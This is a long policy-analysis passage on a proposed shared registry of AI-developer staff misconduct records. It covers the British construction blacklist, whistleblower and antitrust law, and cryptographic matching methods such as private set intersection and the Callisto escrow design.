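From 1993 to 2009, dozens of British building firms paid the Consulting Association to keep a secret file on construction workers. Many of the people in it were trade union activists or had complained about unsafe sites, and firms used it to keep them out of work. The association closely resembled the central register described earlier. Its members contributed records, searched them before hiring, and paid an operator to maintain them.

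### How the Consulting Association worked

The file began with the Economic League, which was founded in 1919 to oppose what its members saw as subversion. When the League closed in 1993, construction companies set up the Consulting Association and put Ian Kerr, a long-serving League employee, in charge. Sir Robert McAlpine, a large builder, provided £10,000 for the League's old construction files. Some members were unhappy because the files contained political comments that they would not have put in a reference. Kerr won them over, partly by offering to edit the files. This account comes mainly from *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013), the report of an inquiry by British MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee.

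Members paid an annual fee, initially £3,500, plus between £1 and £2.20 for each name they checked. A clerk would fax Kerr a list of applicants, and he looked them up in his card index. If he found a card for someone, he told the clerk only that everyone except that person was clear. He then gave the contents of the card to a senior manager at the firm, who decided what to do.

By 2009 Kerr had cards on about 3,200 people, and 43 companies or company divisions had subscribed at some point. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made about 66,000 checks. In the last three years alone, firms paid Kerr's business £478,937, according to Building's *Information Commissioner to serve Enforcement Notices*.

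The Scottish Affairs Committee published extracts from the cards. One worker "showed signs of militancy over safety", and another had drawn safety problems to a site manager's attention. A third was a competent electrician whose employer did not recommend him because of his union activities. Some entries were guesses, such as a supposed link to a shop stewards' committee marked "Not confirmed". One set of cards listed at least 500 people believed to have worked on London's Jubilee Line extension, where there had been a dispute.

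The cards also recorded rejections. According to one, seven companies had not employed a man between 2001 and 2008, though all seven might have been reacting to that same card.

### How it ended

According to an official's testimony to MPs in the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*, the Economic League had kept its records on paper because data protection law then covered only electronic ones. The law later changed, but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no good lead until The Guardian published an article about the Consulting Association in 2008. ICO investigators used phone records to trace Kerr to an office in Droitwich, Worcestershire, and searched it in February 2009.

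They took the card index but left behind at least 90 per cent of the papers, including files on environmental activists, which were later lost. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which McAlpine paid. The regulator ordered 14 firms to stop using the database.

It was much slower to tell the workers. It invited people who thought they might be on file to call, and 2,400 did, but by the time of the MPs' report it had matched only 198 of them to cards. Dave Smith, an engineer who found out, took the builder Carillion to an employment tribunal. Carillion accepted that he had been blacklisted, but he lost because he had worked for it through a subcontractor.

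In 2016 the firms apologised in the High Court and settled with hundreds of workers. By one estimate, 771 people received an average of £65,000 each, or about £50 million in all, but other estimates of the total cost were much higher. In 2018 the Metropolitan Police confirmed that undercover officers had supplied information to the Consulting Association.

### What made the abuse possible

Workers were not told that a card existed and could not appeal, and the Scottish Affairs Committee found that many entries were "little more than gossip". Secrecy probably did the most harm, because it also prevented anyone from correcting the gossip. Firms also had a financial motive, since a safety dispute could delay a project.

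Kerr told MPs that he passed on each card with "no comment and no interpretation" and left the decision to the firm. This is uncomfortably close to the legal advice for an AI registry, which is to supply facts without a score and let a person decide. Leaving the decision to a person did little to protect the building workers, because that person heard only one side. The Scottish Affairs Committee called it "evasive wordplay" to argue that, because firms hired some of the people on the file, it was not a blacklist.

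### What Britain banned

The UK Government's *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* make it illegal to compile, use, sell or supply a blacklist of trade unionists. A list counts as a blacklist if it contains details of past or present union members, or people active in a union, and was compiled so that employers could discriminate against them for that reason.

BIS's official guide, *The Blacklisting of Trade Unionists* (2010), explains that one unlawful purpose is enough to make a list a blacklist, even if the list also has legitimate purposes. Encrypted lists count, and records spread across several linked databases can too, so technical design would not take a registry outside the law. An employer must also take steps to find out how any vetting agency it uses gathers its information. If the facts suggest that an employer used a blacklist, the employer must prove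 that it did not.

The ban covers only union membership and activities. It would protect an AI researcher who raised a safety problem as a union representative, but not one who raised the same problem alone.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will widen the ban on blacklisting in 2027 to cover lists made by third parties or by predictive technology, according to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*. The ban will also cover lists that were not created to discriminate but are later used to do so. A registry created only for security could therefore become an illegal blacklist if a member used it to screen out union organisers.

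### How a critic could end up in an AI registry

AI developers have their own reasons to dislike critics. A safety objection can delay a model's release while rivals catch up, and a public resignation can alarm customers and investors. If a registry accepted vague entries such as "security concern", a firm could file one on every employee who signed a critical open letter.

A stricter standard would help, but employees who criticise their company sometimes also break its rules. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In an interview that June, he said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had earlier given him a warning for sending board members a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising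 concerns.

The registry proposed earlier would accept only documented breaches of written rules. OpenAI might have met that standard by recording that he sent an internal document to outsiders. The entry might have been entirely accurate, but another developer would have learned nothing from it about the memo or the dispute over why he was dismissed.

### Would whistleblower law cover a registry entry?

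Suppose Petra Novak, the engineer who copied 600 files from Alder, took them because she thought they showed that Alder had hidden a dangerous test result, and she sent them to California's attorney general. Alder then files a record saying only that she copied the files.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Novak would probably qualify if she tested models for dangerous abilities, but perhaps not if she wrote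 training code and came across the result by chance.

If she qualifies, she could argue that Alder filed the record in retaliation. Her case would be much weaker against the registry's operator, which is not a frontier developer, or against Birch, which never employed her. She would also have to know that the record exists. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns and lets employees who win in court recover their legal fees, as CalMatters notes, but neither provision helps someone who never learns why she was rejected.

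A much older part of California's Labor Code, which deals directly with blacklisting, forbids an employer to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from finding work, and lets the employee sue for triple damages. An employer may truthfully explain why someone left if another employer asks. But if it volunteers the reason, or uses a mark with a hidden meaning, the law treats that as evidence of a violation. These rules create a further legal risk in California for a central register and for the unexplained marker proposed earlier for open inquiries.

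If Novak worked in Europe, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive would fit her case better. The retaliation it forbids includes blacklisting through a formal or informal agreement across an industry. It protects former staff and contractors as well as current employees, and an employer accused of retaliation must prove it had another reason. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It might apply to the operator and Birch as well as Alder, depending on how each country has written it into national law. But it mainly protects people who report law-breaking, and it protects those who go straight to the press only in limited circumstances.

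The United States has no equivalent federal law. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report AI dangers or security weaknesses to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It does not appear to have passed since.

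### What if the critic really is a saboteur?

A developer cannot ignore motive, because some insiders do serious damage out of conviction. Ana Montes, an American military intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she opposed US policy in Latin America, and took almost no money. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a widely used free software package, protested the invasion of Ukraine by adding code that wiped files on computers in Russia and Belarus. An engineer who believes that a new model could kill millions of people might feel at least as justified in secretly damaging it.

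Very few critics are saboteurs. Suppose 500 of a hypothetical developer's 5,000 staff have objected to its safety practices, and two of them would sabotage a model. A registry of every critic would list 498 harmless people along with the two saboteurs. It would also discourage staff from speaking up, which developers rely on to catch insider threats of every kind. The nuclear industry learned of Sharif Mobley's remarks about holy war only after his arrest, because a colleague had not reported them.

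Evidence of motive is more useful after someone has acted. If two engineers each switch off a safety filter without permission, and one had written that the model must be stopped at any cost, investigators should consider that message. Firms can still limit the record they share to what the engineer did. A direct threat to damage a model should count as an act, but the opinion that nobody should build it should not.

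### Answering evidence that nobody will show you

Notice and appeal are of limited use if the evidence is secret. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 he lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, over alleged links to communists. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 as a draughtsman. The officials who heard his case had never met the informants whose reports they relied on, and Greene was not able to question them.

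The court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the government must normally disclose its evidence to the person it harms "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". He pointed out that informants may misremember or act out of malice. But the court decided only that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such hearings, and left open whether the constitution allowed them. President Eisenhower issued new rules in 1960 that gave contractors' staff a statement of reasons and a right to question witnesses, with exceptions for some secret informants.

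*Greene* limits what government agencies may do, so it would not bind private companies that ran a registry. It would be more relevant if an agency sent developers unexplained recommendations about their staff.

Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some cases that involve secret evidence. Suppose an agency has a report that Novak met a foreign intelligence officer in Vienna. She would first tell her advocate whatever she could about her travels and contacts. The advocate would then read the report and could argue that the informant was unreliable, or that Novak was in California that week. After reading it, though, the advocate could not normally discuss the case with her without permission.

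This works well for mistaken identity but badly for innocent meetings. If Novak thought she was having coffee with an academic, she would not know to mention it. A short summary, such as "a meeting in Vienna in May", would let her explain what happened, but might also expose the informant. British courts require such a summary only in some cases. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that the government did not have to give one to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who lost his clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation.

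Most evidence from a previous employer is much less sensitive. Alder can show Novak the log of what she copied, because she already knows what she did. If showing the log to others would reveal trade secrets, an independent reviewer can read it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of these safeguards would make a registry harder to abuse, but would also make it somewhat less useful for catching insiders.

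| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Record only documented breaches and direct threats, never opinions, complaints, union activity or resignations | Gossip and lists of critics | No warning about a saboteur who has not yet acted |
| Tell people when a firm files a record on them | Secret files | A spy learns that someone has noticed |
| Have an outside reviewer check whether the person had raised a concern before the inquiry began | Retaliation | Delay, and a thief could make a complaint first as cover |
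| Allow an appeal to someone independent who can delete the record | Uncorrected mistakes | Some accurate records will disappear, and hearings may reveal how a firm monitors staff |
| Exclude secret evidence unless the person gets a summary they can answer | Unexplained rejections | Some intelligence warnings never reach the registry |
| Keep a permanent log of searches for auditors | Hidden or casual use | A thief who stole the log would learn who was looking for a job |
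| Penalise firms that file records to punish critics | Malicious reports | Nervous firms report less |

Notice is the safeguard security teams are most likely to resist, but it would usually do little to hinder their work. Alder has already asked Novak about the files, so a letter telling her about the record would not tip her off. Notice is a problem only when a firm suspects someone it has not yet confronted. In that case the firm should restrict the person's access and go to the FBI, which can investigate without telling every other developer.

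## What may competing firms tell one another about staff?

A registry would have competitors talking to one another about whom they hire, even if it treated everyone in it fairly. Competition law limits what they may agree on. Each firm also has secrets to protect, and both a search of the registry and a record in it can reveal some of them.

### Agreeing not to hire, and deciding alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It covers hiring because employers who want the same engineers are competing for them. If Alder, Birch and Cedar agreed not to hire anyone with an open marker in the registry, prosecutors could treat the agreement as a crime, even if the firms never carried it out. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement not to hire "per se", which means they don't ask whether it did any harm or had a good purpose. The maximum prison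 sentence for an individual is ten years.

Now suppose that Birch reads Alder's marker on Petra Novak, asks Alder what happened, and decides for itself. A court would normally judge this exchange under the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. A registry that kept thieves away from model weights, without holding down pay or stopping ordinary moves between firms, would have a reasonable chance of being found lawful.

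The cases in between are difficult. If every developer rejects all applicants who have a marker, a rejected engineer can argue that the firms have an unspoken agreement not to hire them.

### The seamen's registry

In the 1920s shipowners on the Pacific coast ran joint employment offices in San Francisco and San Pedro. A sailor named Anderson sued them, alleging that every seaman had to register, wait his turn and carry a certificate that served as his personal record and the basis of his future employment. A ship's mate had wanted to hire him but had orders to take seamen only from the office, which refused to assign him.

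The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Anderson v. Shipowners Association* (1926) that these facts, if true, showed a violation of the Sherman Act, because each owner had "surrendered his freedom of action" in hiring. The owners said they only wanted to organise employment, but the court considered that irrelevant.

Anderson then lost at trial in the Northern District of California, in *Anderson v. Shipowners' Ass'n of Pacific Coast* (1928). The evidence showed that all the owners hired some men outside the offices. Some companies got half their crews or fewer through the offices, and two did not use them at all. The judge read the Supreme Court's ruling as allowing a joint bureau as long as the owners did not bind themselves to hire only through it.

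The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in *Andersen v. Shipowners' Ass'n of the Pacific Coast* (1929). By then the offices had issued about 54,000 service record books, in which ships' masters reported on each man's ability, his conduct and why he left. One or two companies insisted on seeing the book, others liked to see it, and many never asked for it. The court found no sign that the owners had used the system as a blacklist.

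This case is encouraging for a registry of staff conduct, but AI developers shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The associations had removed the statement that nobody could get work without registering before the trial, and the courts considered only the practice at the time of trial. The sailor also carried the book himself, so he could read what a captain had written about him.

The owners won largely because they could show how differently they behaved from one another. AI developers could collect similar evidence by having an auditor count how often each developer hires someone with a record. If no developer ever did, the count would help the engineer's case instead.

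### Shutting someone out without a hearing

The best-known case on joint exclusion without a hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to firms in New York. In February 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly told him that its policy was not to disclose its reasons. One of his two businesses soon closed and the other shrank.

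The court called this a group boycott, which broke the Sherman Act unless another law justified it. The exchange's legal duty to police its members could have justified some joint refusals to deal, but not one made without telling Silver the charges or letting him answer them.

AI developers have no such duty. If they jointly refused to hire Novak, giving her a hearing first would not make the refusal lawful, though a hearing might help if Congress ever gave a registry legal backing.

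The exchange also objected that giving reasons would expose its informants to defamation suits. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that qualified privilege, which protects honest mistakes, already addressed that risk, and that the exchange could hold its hearings in private. AI developers' lawyers would probably raise the same objection, and a court could reject it on the same grounds.

Later case law is more favourable to joint bodies. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court held that a buying cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member without a hearing. The member first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. An AI engineer might be able to show this, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and someone who specialises in that work has few other potential employers.

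### The Silicon Valley agreements

In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, now a leading AI developer, and five other companies (Apple, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar) over agreements not to "cold call" one another's staff. Cold calling means approaching people who have not applied for a job. The department considered the agreements illegal even though the companies could still hire anyone who applied unprompted.

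The six companies settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. It banned such agreements for five years and imposed no fine. Each company could still decide on its own not to recruit from another, but it could not ask others to do the same. Lucasfilm, the film company, accepted similar terms soon afterwards.

Seven firms settled a class action on behalf of about 64,000 employees for a total of $435 million, or about $6,800 per employee before lawyers' fees. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar paid $20 million between them. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel offered $324.5 million, which Judge Lucy Koh rejected as too low, and they settled for $415 million in 2015.

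These companies were trying to keep their own staff, whereas a registry would warn other firms about people who have left. But if a registry deterred engineers from leaving, it would reduce competition to hire them in much the same way.

### The rules in force now

In January 2025 the Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal competition law, replaced their earlier advice to employers with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025). The guidelines confirm that agreements not to hire, including agreements to ask another company's permission before recruiting its staff, can lead to criminal charges. So Birch can ask Alder what Novak did, but it should never ask whether Alder objects to its hiring her.

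Exchanging sensitive employment information can also be illegal if it is likely to harm competition, even when nobody intends harm and a third party handles the data. The DOJ and FTC's examples concern pay and benefits rather than misconduct, so a registry should not include salaries, stock or job offers.

The guidelines also warn about third parties that turn shared data into pay recommendations. Such recommendations can be illegal even if each firm is free to ignore them. By analogy, an operator that rated engineers "do not hire" would take a bigger legal risk than one that passed on what a former employer saw.

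Until 2023, the agencies said they would not normally challenge an exchange of pay data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed, and nobody could tell which figures came from which firm. They then withdrew the policies containing this safe harbour, which left employers unsure whether such exchanges were still safe, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025). In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

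This makes little difference to a personnel registry, which could never have met those conditions, because a record on Novak is useful only if it names her and arrives soon after the event.

The 2025 guidelines may not last either. Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ Substantially Revise Guidance on Application of Antitrust Laws* (2025) points out that the agencies issued them two working days before President Trump's inauguration, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice to chair the FTC. The guidelines don't bind courts, and juries can be sceptical of prosecutions over agreements between employers. In 2022 a jury acquitted DaVita, a dialysis company, of agreeing with competitors not to poach staff.

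### Does the 2015 cybersecurity law help?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The act is still in force in early December 2026, but Congress has extended it only to 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

The act lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026)). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but at the start of November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech (Federal News Network's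 *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)).

Even a permanent act might not cover staff records. If Alder told other developers that someone had used a particular program to move training code past its filters, the exemption would probably apply, because that describes a method of attack. The exemption is much less likely to cover Novak's name, because companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat.

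Government guidance from 2016 lists hiring decisions and disciplinary actions in personnel files among the information that is unlikely to count as directly related. Alder could argue that her name does count because she is the threat. But the act does not protect boycotts, so it would not cover an agreement to reject her.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most honest cooperation on safety between AI developers would probably survive a legal challenge, but that fear of an investigation deters them. He wants the law to reassure them. He discusses shared testing, incident reports and pauses in development, not staff records, so each of his proposals needs to be checked to see whether it would suit a registry.

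One proposal is to widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under this law, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual losses rather than three times that amount. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. It doesn't cover a shared database of records on engineers, so Congress would have to add that.

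Felstead also sees considerable merit in the Law Reform Institute's draft law, which is modelled on the 2015 act. It would exempt any exchange of information "relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. Alder's report on a suspected thief of model weights might qualify, depending on how Congress defined the risk.

The same wording could also protect a blacklist. Under the institute's proposal, the DOJ and FTC could ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, but a rejected engineer would apparently lose the right to sue under antitrust law. If Congress passed a law like this, it should exclude agreements about whom to hire from protection, as the 2015 act does with boycotts.

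The agencies could also write new guidelines on collaboration, with a safe harbour for AI safety. They could do this without Congress, but guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw them. The old safe harbours mostly covered groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and Felstead accepts that a similar limit would not help the leading developers.

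The proposal that best suits a registry is to use the DOJ's business review procedure, which requires no new law. Companies describe a plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The developers could submit the registry's actual rules, including a ban on joint hiring decisions. The department may decline to answer, and even a favourable answer would not bind it later or stop engineers and state governments from suing. Felstead suspects that AI developers have not tried this partly because they might not get a clear answer.

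### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. An exchange of information can be a concerted practice in itself if it makes a competitor's future conduct easier to predict. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice. British law has a very similar rule.

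The European Commission now applies Article 101 to hiring. In June 2025 it fined Delivery Hero and Glovo, two food delivery companies, €329 million in total for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's staff.

The closest European precedent for a registry is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a Spanish register that banks used to share records of borrowers' debts. The Court of Justice held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied a record, and every lender can use it on equal terms.

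An AI registry could easily meet the last condition by admitting small developers on the same terms as large ones. The first condition looks much harder to meet for companies that train the most capable models. The second conflicts with the design proposed earlier, in which a marker prompts Birch to ask Alder. Failing these conditions would not make the registry illegal, but its members would have to show that its benefits justified it.

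### What a search or a record gives away

Even a lawful exchange can harm a firm's business. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage. The Forum's own agreement covers matters much less personal than hiring.

| What a rival sees | What it could infer |
|---|---|
| Birch searches for Novak | Birch is about to hire her, so a counter-offer would have to come soon |
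| The search is of a kind reserved for people with access to weights | Which team she would join |
| Birch searches for six chip designers in a month | Birch may be designing its own chip |
| Alder's record names the code that Novak copied | What Alder is working on |
| Alder's record explains how it noticed the copying | What Alder monitors, and what it failed to block |
| Alder files far more records than other firms | Alder has weak security, or simply looks harder |

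The candidate can suffer too. If Novak works at Cedar, and Cedar sees Birch's search before she has an offer, Cedar learns that she wants to leave. Competition law also discourages rivals from exchanging information such as hiring plans, so hiding those plans reduces the legal risk.

### An operator and a list of codes

One remedy is to use an operator that no developer controls. Birch sends its search to the operator, and Alder never sees it. But the operator then learns every member's hiring plans, unless cryptography conceals them. It also understands the evidence less well than Alder does, and may not recognise a weak record. Using an operator doesn't solve a competition-law problem either, because an illegal exchange is still illegal when it passes through a third party.

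Firms could report what happened by choosing a code from a fixed list instead of writing an account. Alder would choose "copied internal files to personal storage" rather than describe the 600 training files, so Birch would learn nothing about Alder's projects or its monitoring.

It would also learn much less about Novak. An engineer who took 600 files in the weeks before she resigned would get the same code as one who emailed himself a single presentation to finish at home. Extra codes for how much was copied, how sensitive it was and whether it was returned would distinguish the two. But no code could convey that Novak says her manager agreed and the manager does not remember, which may be the most important fact in the case.

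The operator should publish what each code means. California law treats a mark with a hidden meaning as evidence of blacklisting, and Novak cannot dispute a code she does not understand. She could also give Birch her own account, if Alder agreed in writing that this would not breach her duty of confidentiality.

### Delaying and batching

If Birch sends all its searches once a month, nobody can tell from their timing which candidate is close to an offer. A candidate would wait about two weeks on average, and a leading researcher might accept another job in the meantime. Birch could avoid most of this risk by making the offer first and letting the new employee start on less sensitive work. It would then need the search result only before giving the employee access to model weights.

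Batching doesn't hide how many people a firm is hiring. Birch may not lawfully disguise the number by adding decoy searches for people it doesn't intend to hire, because federal law requires each search to have a genuine purpose and the candidate's written authorisation.

Withholding the searcher's name offers only modest protection in such a small industry. If six developers belong to the registry and Alder hears that "a member" has asked about Novak, the searcher must be one of the other five, and perhaps only two of those are hiring people who write training code.

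California requires the operator to check an old allegation before repeating it, and that check might alert Alder to a search. Alder could instead confirm all its current records every three months, whether or not anyone had searched for them, so that a request to confirm would not reveal a search. But a busy security team might confirm 30 records in an afternoon without rechecking any of them.

Delaying records is a worse idea than delaying searches, because a late record would miss people who move straight to a competitor. If Alder waited six months to file, a rival would learn less about its current projects, but the record would come too late for Birch, where Novak applied within weeks of leaving. xAI says that Xuechen Li also copied files shortly before he was due to join OpenAI.

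### Keeping decisions inside each firm

Each firm should keep its hiring decision private. If Birch never tells Alder or the operator whether it hired Novak, they cannot copy its decision or put pressure on it. This is probably the most valuable safeguard under competition law, because it makes an agreement not to hire much harder to police.

It also leaves out favorable findings. If Birch investigated thoroughly, found the manager's forgotten message approving the copying, and hired her, Cedar would still see only Alder's code when she next applied for a job. American nuclear plants avoid this problem by sharing the names of people who passed as well as those who failed. Birch could instead give its evidence to Novak, who could ask the operator to correct the record.

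Inside Birch, only a few security staff need to read what Alder filed. They can tell the hiring manager whether Novak is suitable, suitable with limits on her access, or unsuitable. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, called a clean team, to keep one side's secrets from the other's sales staff. However, the hiring manager, who knows the job best, may need to know the reason for a limit on access to judge whether it would work.

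An outside auditor would need access to the information that the firms hide from one another. The auditor could check that every search had a signed form and compare how each firm treats people with similar records. If Birch, Cedar and the rest had rejected all 40 applicants with the code for copied files, including those who had taken only one presentation, the auditor should ask each firm for its reasons. That could uncover an unspoken agreement, although probably too late to help the first engineers it had kept out of work.

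## Can firms check a candidate without opening their files to one another?

Birch wants to know whether the registry has a record on Petra Novak, but doesn't want anyone to learn that it may hire her. The registry's operator wants to answer without revealing who else is on file. Cryptography can meet both needs, though the simplest method fails.

### Why scrambled names are not secret

The simplest method is hashing. A hash function turns any text, such as a name and date of birth, into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can reverse the calculation. Alder could file a hash of Novak's details, and Birch could hash its candidate's details and look for the same string.

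But anyone who has the list can guess who is on it by hashing every plausible name and date of birth and checking which results appear. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* lists 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names, which combine into about 8.4 billion full names. Fifty years contain about 18,000 possible birth dates, so there are roughly 150 trillion combinations of name and birth date.

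One gaming graphics card can compute 27.7 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. At that rate, it would try all the combinations in about an hour and a half.

A deliberately slow hash function gives limited protection. With one such function, bcrypt, the same card made only about 305,000 tries a second, so the full search would take about 16 years. But a rival that already had a list of Alder's 5,000 staff, perhaps from a networking site, would need to try only the possible birth dates for each name, which would take about five minutes.

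Ed Felten, a former chief technologist at the FTC, made the same point about Social Security numbers in 2012. There are only a billion possible numbers, so a laptop could hash them all within minutes. In 2024 FTC staff put the time at a few seconds. They also cited the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking therapy. The agency alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing.

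Mixing a secret key into every hash would keep outsiders from guessing. It would not stop the members, who would all need the key.

### Matching with two secret numbers

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about the entries. In one version, each party holds its own secret number, so neither can guess the other's entries on its own.

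In a toy example, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. A public formula turns Novak's details into the number 4 and those of another engineer on file into 9. Birch chooses 3 as its secret exponent, and the operator chooses 5.

1. Birch raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64. The remainder after dividing by 23 is 18, and Birch sends that to the operator.
2. The operator raises 18 to the power of 5, gets a remainder of 3, and sends it back.
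3. The operator raises its own two entries to the power of 5. The 4 becomes 12 and the 9 becomes 8. It sends Birch both results in random order.
4. Birch raises these to the power of 3. The 12 becomes 3 and the 8 becomes 6.

The 3 matches the operator's reply in step 2, so Novak is on file. They match because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. The 6 matches nothing.

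Birch has learned that the registry holds two records and that one of them is on Novak. Birch can't tell who the other person is. The operator knows that Birch searched for one person, but not who it was or whether there was a match.

Numbers this small offer no protection. Birch knows that the operator turned 18 into 3, so it could try the exponents from 1 to 10 and find that only 5 works. It could then calculate anyone's code and discover that the 8 belongs to the other engineer. Real systems use primes more than 600 digits long, or a related method with shorter numbers, to make trying every exponent impractical.

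With full-sized numbers, Birch can test a new name only by sending it to the operator, which can refuse. The operator should also choose a new exponent for each search. Birch now knows that 12 stands for Novak, so if the exponent stayed the same, Birch could look for 12 in later lists without asking about her again.

### Private matching in use

Google's Password Checkup tool, launched in 2019, uses this kind of matching on a much larger scale. It compares users' logins with more than four billion stolen ones without showing Google the users' logins. In the first month it checked 21 million logins and flagged about 1.5 per cent. An AI registry would probably hold thousands of records rather than billions, and an ordinary laptop could run the calculations for a search in seconds. The main expense would be paying people to investigate the matches.

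Employers have used a related technique, joint computation on encrypted data, to study pay. In 2017 more than 100 employers in the Boston area, with about 167,000 staff, calculated the local gender pay gap without showing one another their payrolls. They wanted only totals and averages, whereas a registry has to return a result for a named person.

Many organisations share sensitive data without using such methods. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a Canadian programme in which 106 research and education institutions send unencrypted network logs to CANARIE, their internet provider. CANARIE looks for internet addresses that have contacted several institutions, which may be a sign of an attack. The paper proposes a way to reveal only those addresses.

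Through a programme called Lantern, technology companies also warn one another about accounts that people use to exploit children. Each member can read the usernames, email addresses and other signals that the others upload. In 2025, 31 companies took part and shared nearly a million signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. Lantern's members evidently trust one another enough to share this information openly, but it is doubtful that AI developers would do the same with their engineers' names. No AI developer is known to have tried private matching for staff records either.

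### Keeping a report sealed until there are two

Private matching still reveals a single unconfirmed report to Birch, whereas the escrow design described earlier would withhold it. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes such arrangements for sexual harassment, whistleblowing and other matters in which the first person to speak takes the greatest risk. The reporter leaves a complaint with an intermediary, who forwards it only if someone else accuses the same person.

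An ordinary intermediary could read what firms submit. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic version for survivors of sexual assault, run by the non-profit of the same name. If AI developers adapted it, Alder's report on Novak would go through these steps.

Alder's computer disguises Novak's identifier and sends it to a key server, which applies a secret key without receiving the original identifier. Alder's computer then removes the disguise, leaving a long, random-looking number. Any other firm that enters the same identifier gets the same number.

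The computer derives a tag and a straight line from this number. The database uses the tag for matching. Suppose the line is y = 2x + 5. The line crosses the vertical axis at 5, which is the key that locks Alder's report. Alder has account number 1, so it deposits the point where x is 1, which is (1, 7), along with the tag and the locked report. Countless lines pass through (1, 7), so the point alone doesn't reveal the key.

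Later Cedar, with account number 3, reports Novak too and deposits the point (3, 11). The database finds two identical tags and alerts a reviewer, who alone can decrypt the points. Only one line passes through both, and it crosses the axis at 5, so the reviewer can unlock the reports. If Alder had reported Novak twice, it would have deposited the same point both times, and nothing would have opened. (Callisto does this arithmetic with remainders too, using a prime of 78 digits.)

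### How secure is Callisto, and who uses it?

Rajan and colleagues explained their design informally and promised a formal proof in a later paper. They acknowledged that a competing design, from *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), already had such a proof. That design also lets each reporter choose how many matching reports must exist before their own is opened.

In *Cryptography for #MeToo*, Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019) found three weaknesses in Callisto. A malicious user could force a genuine report open by filing under a false identity or another user's. A user working with whoever ran the database could count the reports against any named person. The key server's operator could also see when each user filed. Kuykendall and colleagues designed WhoToo to prevent all three. It splits control among several servers and uses signatures that stay anonymous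 until enough people have accused the same person.

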